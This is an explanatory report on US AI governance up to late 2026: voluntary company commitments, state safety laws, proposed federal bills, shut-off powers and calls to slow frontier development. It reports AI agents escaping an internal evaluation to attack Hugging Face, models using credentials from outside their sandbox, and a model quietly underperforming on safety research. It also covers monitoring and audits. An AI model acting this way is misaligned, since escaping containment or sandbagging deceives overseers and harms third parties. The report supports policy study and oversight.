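The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. In London, Harris highlighted its call for rigorous legal review and its commitment that military AI will always operate within international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. States that endorse the declaration also agree that they should test their systems, train their users, and be able to deactivate any system that behaves in unintended ways. The deactivation provision resembles the emergency shut-off that Harris now wants from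 AI companies. The February version included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States left that out of the revised text in November.

Harris's figure of 30 nations matches what she announced at the time, though State Department diplomats did much of the rallying. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had joined, including South Korea but not China or Russia.

The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections or penalties. Its most important element, respect for international humanitarian law, was already binding on the states that endorsed it. It still gives military officials a shared list of good practices that critics can hold them to. But most of the states that joined early were American allies or partners, and the United States worries more about the weapons of states that stayed out. The support of 30 such governments for principles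 that required little of them is almost no evidence of whether China would accept limits on its AI development.

### The company commitments of 2023

Seven companies made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. Harris had met the heads of four leading AI companies in May 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) credited the commitments jointly to Biden and Harris. That credit comes from her own administration, but Harris herself claimed only to have helped with the commitments.

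The companies made eight promises:

- to have their own staff and outsiders try to make a model do dangerous things, a practice known as red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with governments and each other;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to help people recognize AI-generated sound and images;
- to report publicly what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
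- to study harms to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- to use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The red-teaming was to cover biological, chemical and nuclear threats, hacking, and a model's ability to control other systems. All three dangers on Harris's 2026 list were therefore at least partly on the companies' 2023 list, though she left one out in London.

The first version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it did not cover a new model that only matched the best on the market. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

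The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. This is good evidence for Harris's statement in Seoul that her administration saw the commitments as a starting point. Her London speech also supports that statement. In it, she called the commitments "an initial step" and a minimum, warned that some technology companies put profit first when nobody regulates them, and asked for legislation. The Washington Times (2023), a conservative newspaper, reported her call for legislation. Congress did not pass such a law before she left office.

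To check whether the 16 companies had kept the eight promises, Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for evidence in the companies' public statements up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

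The companies scored highest, 92% on average, on helping people recognize AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. All 16 had reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but it can't be right given the individual scores they report.) So little evidence of protection is worrying because a stolen model is hard to recall. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

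A company could have kept its promises and still scored low, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish proof and have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. A high score may reflect work, such as testing models, that a company would have done without the promises. Some promises were also too vague to score reliably. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises and suggest that, six months after signing, companies report what they have done and what they would have done anyway.

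The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows another limit of the voluntary commitments. OpenAI, the company with the best score, was testing its agents' hacking skills at the time, the kind of test for dangerous abilities it had promised in 2023. But the eight promises included little about how to contain a dangerous model during such tests.

### From promises to state laws

Harris's boldest claim is that the company commitments became the basis of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Those laws require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company explains how it will look for severe risks and respond to any it finds. Some of the links between the commitments and the laws are much better documented than others.

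None of the eight promises was to write a framework. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The promises may have led to these frameworks, since a company that has just promised the White House to test for dangerous abilities might well write down what it will do about the results. But the main evidence for this link is the timing. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the November summit, and researchers outside the companies were promoting frameworks too.

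The later links are stronger. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks. California's legislators then wrote, in the findings at the start of their 2025 law, that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, and that voluntary reporting was too uneven. The legislators deliberately made a voluntary practice mandatory. The New York and Illinois laws resemble California's closely enough to suggest borrowing.

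The documents connect the laws to the companies' frameworks, while the link from those frameworks to the White House is a reasonable inference. The 2023 commitments probably made it easier to ask more of companies later, but they were one influence among several, so "basis" is too strong a word.

### What Trump revoked and what survived

Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than the commitments by requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, removing the main federal step from promises to legal duties. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments stayed in place after the order was revoked, although no agency had been monitoring them.

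The US AI Safety Institute that Harris announced in London also survived, in an altered form. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements letting the institute examine their models. In May 2026, according to the accounting firm EY, several leading developers voluntarily agreed to give CAISI access to new models before release. Harris left the institute out of her account in Seoul, though it may be the most durable thing she announced in London.

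Conservatives criticized both the policy and Harris's grasp of the subject. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation, and commentators mocked Harris for telling a meeting in July 2023 that AI was "kind of a fancy thing". The order was less of a burden on companies than the platform implied. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, it applied mainly to the government and included measures to promote innovation. Harris's remark was clumsy, but in her London speech less than four months later she was specific about the dangers of AI and the limits of voluntary promises. It is unclear from the speech how much of the thinking was her own.

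### The accord of September 2026

Harris did not name the new round of commitments that she found so similar to the first. She almost certainly meant the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, two weeks before her lecture. The accord's title overstates its content. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

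The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each developer should monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and for alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. It should also make sure that its models do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

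| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Role of outsiders | Try to make models misbehave; report flaws | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Role of the board | None specified | A committee oversees the controls |
| Reports to the public | Abilities, limits and safety tests | Not among the four layers |
| Bias, privacy and fake media | Included | Not among the four layers |
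| Relation to law | Promises last until regulation replaces them | Turning them into law "may eventually" make sense |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

Harris was right that the two rounds of commitments have much the same force, but their content differs more than she acknowledged. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) describes an agreement with no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. The accord is narrower and omits most of the social harms, which Harris also mostly dropped between London and Seoul. It is more demanding on the subject it does cover, because an outside tester tries to make a model misbehave, while an auditor checks whether the company would notice if it did.

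OpenAI failed on that second question in July. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor with access to the board might have given staff another way to get those warnings to it. But under the accord the auditor's findings go to the board, with no promise that the public or a regulator will see them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A clean audit may show little about a company's safety if the company chose what the auditor examined.

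Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected competition to enforce it. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they can rarely see inside each other's laboratories, and they share an interest in avoiding regulation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the same event that developers were "moving together as one", which sounds more like cooperation than mutual policing. Trump also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball noted that he left out the FTC, the agency best placed to punish a company for a false promise to consumers.

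Harris also implied that the Trump administration, unlike hers, saw voluntary commitments as the end point. That is fair to Trump, who opposes new federal rules and said that AI companies should police themselves, but unfair to some of the accord's signatories. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start", and the text leaves room for later legislation. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that technical progress had made the proposals of a House task force on AI obsolete, and that consensus on legislation was elusive. Biden and Harris wanted a federal law but failed to get one, so the companies' commitments to the White House were still voluntary when she spoke in Seoul.

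## The rules Harris wants for AI companies in the United States

By early December 2026, the federal government had made almost none of Harris's four requirements law, but some states had gone further. California requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois will require the same starting in January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly audits in 2028. No American law yet gives the government a power designed to shut down a dangerous AI model, though in June the federal government forced a company to withdraw two models by other means.

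### Four requirements without the details

Oversight means that a public body watches what developers do and can make them change it. Testing examines a model at a chosen moment, while monitoring follows a model or a company over time. Either is independent only if the developer does not control who does the work, what they see or what they report. Transparency means disclosure, to the public or only to officials. Accountability means that somebody faces consequences for doing badly. Harris put transparency and accountability together, but a company could publish an honest account of poor safety work and face no consequences.

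Very different laws would fit her words:

| Requirement | A lenient rule | A strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Robust oversight | An agency collects companies' reports | An agency must approve each model before release |
| Independent monitoring and testing | A yearly audit by a firm the company chooses | Permanent assessors whom the government chooses |
| Transparency and accountability | A published safety policy and small fines | Published test results and fines that hurt |
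| Emergency safety shut-off | The company keeps a shutdown procedure | Officials can order a shutdown at once |

Harris had asked for a federal oversight body in September, but she did not say where in this range her rules would fall or which companies they would cover. Lawmakers can base the threshold for coverage on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but such a threshold goes out of date. A threshold based on revenue spares small firms but misses well-funded start-ups that have nothing to sell yet. A threshold based on what a model can do is closest to the danger but requires testing the model first.

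### What the states require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and protect whistleblowers. They must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary.

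The framework has to deal with risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill set no standard for the framework and only required companies to explain whether and how they manage such risks. A developer can therefore comply with the law by following a weak framework, while one that promises more takes on a heavier legal duty. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design the safeguards, makes them disclose their reasons, and keeps the power to check. They also call the law a first step that California will have to strengthen.

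Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers. The public might not have seen a report anyway, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

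The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just at the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers described the registration process for developers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

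Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the California law and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework but need not evaluate the framework itself.

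States can also sue. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the case succeeds, other developers will learn what a court considers adequate. But lawsuits set safety standards slowly, since they come after the damage and can take years.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

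On October 15, the day after Harris spoke, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would get access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the four organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

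The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence and power. A bank examiner works for the government, has a legal right to enter, and reports to people who can order the bank to change, whereas METR's staff are inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Still, this arrangement is the closest thing in the United States to the independent monitoring Harris asked for. It goes further than the Illinois audits in one respect, because assessors who are present all year can see how a company uses a model before release, while a yearly auditor might see only records.

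California may make such access compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published recommendations on November 18 that would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise for the recommendations, Thomas Woodside of the advocacy group Secure AI Project took this to include mandatory embedded evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI pointed out in the same collection that the recommendations leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays the assessors.

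Bullock found that encouraging, but the assessors' independence depends heavily on the answer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage bonds paid the firms that rated them, and those firms gave top grades to bonds that later collapsed. An AI company could also drop an assessor who found too many problems. The state could prevent this by choosing assessors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. It could build on two laws Newsom recently signed, one setting up a framework for independent verification organizations and the other creating a public register of AI auditors.

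The White House also wants outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), reported that its Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire them. The deadline makes companies more likely to go through with the audits they promised in September, but it does not settle who chooses the auditor.

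### What Washington has done

Trump signed an executive order in early June creating a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Developers can give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* collected early reactions. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator, thought the 30 days a reasonable compromise but asked what the government would learn about models already in use inside companies. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, called the order a mistaken step toward licensing and objected that the administration was classifying the details.

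Several bills in Congress would go further. The best known is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The bill would license private verification organizations to judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate, a harder question than Illinois auditors must answer. It would also require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Under the interpretation in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this would cover every model that breaks out of its test environment. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative from Virginia, wanted to add containment rules to the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker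 hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

Trahan published a revised version in November. It would set a federal minimum that states may exceed, and it adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Two stronger bills followed within about two weeks: the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, requiring the regulator to approve any advanced model before it is released.

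Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalize some of today's AI. Harris's four requirements would let companies keep building frontier models under supervision, so they are much closer to the FRONTIER Act than to this bill.

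### Three kinds of shut-off

A shut-off could mean a company's ability to stop its own model, a government's power to order the company to stop it, or a control built into the chips the model runs on. A company can cut off its customers' access, stop the computers running the model, or revoke an agent's passwords and permissions. A government order works only if the company is able to carry it out. A chip control might work without the company's cooperation. For example, a chip could run at full speed only while it held a valid digital licence, which officials could decline to renew.

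The Commerce Department already used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until July 1. Lawfare described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, but in this case Americans lost access too. Anthropic could comply because it runs the models on computers it controls and had not published them for download.

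So a legal power to stop a model exists in practice, though nobody designed it for that purpose. It had no public threshold for use, and it may not have stopped the models completely, since a company can withdraw a model from customers and keep using it internally. A power to block or withdraw products would not have covered the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, which were running in an internal evaluation before any public release.

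OpenAI had the technical means to stop those agents, but took days to notice what they were doing and contain them. An official with the power to order a shutdown would have known even less. Under California's 15-day rule or New York's 72-hour rule, a report could easily have arrived after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Chip controls would have had the same weakness, because somebody would still have had to decide to use them. They would be more useful against a stolen model running on the thief's computers, if the chips in those computers had the controls. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes building in such controls because hackers could use them too.

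Better monitoring could have helped in July, as could an automatic stop, such as cutting an agent's network access as soon as it reached a forbidden address. California's November recommendations come closest to this. They would require companies to develop independently verified shutdown protocols and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" requirement in 2024 but revived the idea in an order this September, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. For all these proposals, *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the trade blog Bureau of AI, sensibly argues that lawmakers should decide in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown and who may order it, and that companies should practise the procedure. A mistaken order would be very disruptive, since ChatGPT alone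 has more than a billion monthly users.

### The case against binding rules

The most familiar objection is that audits and reports take up skilled people's time, and that delays can hold back useful products as well as dangerous ones. California official Nick Maduros answered that safety and innovation are "two sides of the same coin", but they sometimes conflict, as Harris accepts in calling for a slowdown. A better answer is that the state laws apply mainly to very large companies and don't make any of them wait for permission to release a model. The objection is much stronger against the MONITOR Act, because under it a slow regulator could hold up a model that defenders need to find flaws in their software.

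Many opponents of state laws would accept a single federal one. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promoted the July version of the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI had proposed a similar plan in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states, which could no longer make their own rules on the subject.

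One national rule makes sense because the same model serves customers in every state, but people disagree about what states should lose in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner for *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". In a statement published by Capitol Releases, AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, suggested as a compromise that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. None of the three leading bills in December would preempt stronger state laws, so the side that wants states to be free to go further is winning for now.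 The three state laws are also so similar that the patchwork is less of a burden than the word suggests.

Critics also doubt that officials know enough to regulate frontier AI. The companies have most of the expertise, and rules written by people who misunderstand the technology could require useless tests. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours the FRONTIER Act partly for this reason. The Act's July version leaves technical judgements to licensed verifiers, who can change their methods faster than Congress can change a law. The government could also hire more experts. The earlier Obernolte-Trahan draft would have given the federal testing center, CAISI, $100 million a year, according to LawAI.

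Money will not solve the problem entirely, because there are few experts and they move between AI companies and government. Since contributing to the Carnegie report on California's law, one expert has gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the state emergency office that receives incident reports. Officials who hope to work for a developer may treat it leniently, so rules on changing jobs could matter as much as salaries.

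The most serious objection is that officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike or help its rivals. The June withdrawal makes this easy to imagine. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported that month, so outsiders had little to judge its decisions by.

But leaving the law as it is would not protect companies from this, because the government already has the power it used in June. A new law could limit that power. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a fast hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the emergency order. The developer could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), no federal official could restrict a frontier model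 on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. Companies that ignored an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer that fears arbitrary treatment would be better off under this law than it is now, unless officials gave a different reason for acting.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins, as Harris had hoped, and take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in November, Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. Transformer concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale expected the subject to top the new Congress's agenda.

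Any bill still needs Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, which would take Republican votes. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, but on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends on January 3. A modest law on reporting and audits has the best chance, since Republicans have already backed the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. A general ban on superintelligence has very little chance. Casar has said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the new Congress.

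California could act sooner. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January to turn the November recommendations into law, including the shutdown power and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called the states the best chance for fast action. That seems right for California, where a Democratic governor and legislature can pass a law without Trump's approval. The law would reach most of the leading American developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

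## The call to slow the development of frontier AI

In Seoul, Harris repeated a call she had made on X in mid-September 2026 for frontier AI development to slow down. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown at about the same time. There is good evidence that AI is improving faster than people can make it safe. It is less certain that developers would use extra time well, and a country that slowed down alone would probably lose its lead before long.

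### What counts as a slowdown

A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of development without stopping it. In a pause, developers stop some or all of the work and resume later. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a version in which a developer stops when one of its models fails a test for dangerous abilities, its rivals stop similar work too, and everyone resumes once adequate safeguards are in place. A ban has no planned end. Sanders and Casar want both a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Another option is to build the means of slowing down later, such as ways to check what a company is training, without changing the pace now.

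A slowdown could be mild. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. At half that speed, it would still triple in a year, whereas during a full pause no new model would raise it.

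AI companies usually call a slowdown "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, reach a chosen level of capability. By that definition, a company that releases models less often but keeps training stronger ones for its own use has not slowed down.

### How the companies came to ask for one

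In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as Transformer reported. By then, its models were writing most of its new code. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They thought AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

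Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers were not yet asking any company to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they turned to the US government because no company could risk slowing down alone.

By the start of August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz relayed an early count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Those shares are too small to show what most employees think, but the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants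 a halt, found the statement too mild. Soares argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close it at once. Mowshowitz thought the statement needed milder wording to get so many signatures.

Requests for an immediate slowdown followed in September. OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier work after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers urged the companies not to wait for a law and to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify.

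On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that more capable agents that behaved as badly could cause a catastrophe. He worried that a group of such agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

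Amodei asked for a slowdown rather than a pause. Training would continue, but companies would take the time they needed to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He wanted democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and then to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). In these statements, neither man committed his company to a particular pace. Musk had also called for a six-month pause by signing an open letter in March 2023, and he announced xAI less than four months later.

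### Harris and other Democrats

Harris had joined the call by September 14. In her post, she wrote that frontier AI was advancing worryingly fast and that its development had to slow down so that rules and safeguards could catch up, according to Herald Economy's *AI속도 늦춰야” 오바마·해리스까지 가세…2028 美대선 쟁점 되나* (2026). She called on Congress to create a federal body to oversee AI, and on President Trump to pursue an international treaty. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) also described her calls for federal oversight and international agreements.

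The post was probably KFBK News Radio's source when it attributed calls for an oversight body and a treaty to Harris in October. The treaty would go further than the common standards she asked for in Seoul, because it would bind the countries that joined it. The US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote.

Other prominent Democrats commented on AI in the same few days without asking for a slowdown. Former president Barack Obama said government had to deal with serious safety problems, anticipate the effects on jobs and children, and prepare laws that would spread the benefits widely. He also advised Democrats to campaign on AI. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails* (2026) overstates his position, since his published remarks are about rules and planning. Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, told NBC it was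 very dangerous for Congress to do nothing and the White House to take no real action while AI advanced so fast. Harris and Buttigieg are both possible presidential candidates in 2028, but only Harris had taken a position on the pace of development.

### The argument for slowing down

Harris gave only a short version of the argument, and Amodei a fuller one. It has three premises:

1. AI capabilities are advancing faster than the safeguards against their dangers.
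2. Given more time, developers and governments would improve those safeguards.
3. Developers can slow down without causing something worse.

If all of this is true, slowing down is sensible. Critics have attacked every part of it.

### Whether capabilities are outrunning safeguards

In March 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that took a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, METR put that task length at up to 27 hours. METR had moved to new and harder tasks, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, and most of its tasks involve software. But it also found models improving at work that is hard to score. METR does not sell AI, so the evidence of rapid progress does not depend on claims by companies that benefit from sounding powerful.

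AI is also doing more of the work of AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures support Amodei's claim that AI helps to build its successors, but they don't show that it could do the whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that it had tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. It found that the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings.

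Safeguards are harder to measure, and some have improved a great deal. Help Net Security reported in November that when Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If developers could trust such results, it would be hard to argue that safety work was falling behind.

But AISI found that tests and monitoring are both becoming less reliable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so a model that learns to behave well in one setting may not do so in another. Developers are getting better at correcting the faults they can see, but their methods for finding other faults are becoming less effective. On balance the premise looks right, though nobody can quantify the gap.

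Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a different doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. A hospital, for example, does not become dependent on a new model the day it is released. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

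Their argument is strong for jobs, schools and most businesses, where harm usually comes with adoption, but weaker for loss of control. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that no customer had used, so slow adoption offered no protection. Hugging Face did show resilience by detecting and containing the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, as Nolan reported. But such defences take time to build, so someone who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues about resilience could still favour a slowdown.

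### What the extra time would buy

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study those faults directly. Amodei believes that spending even one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

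His comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may learn equally little about the models of 2029 by studying those of 2026. One reply is that deception and collusion have already appeared, so a method that reliably prevented them now would at least be worth trying on later models, though nobody knows how well it would work.

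Extra time may also produce more safety research than it used to, because AI can do some of the work. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But OpenAI found in November that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when it believed it was doing safety research, compared with about 16% when the same kind of coding supported capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was working less well. People will have to check such work closely, which is slow.

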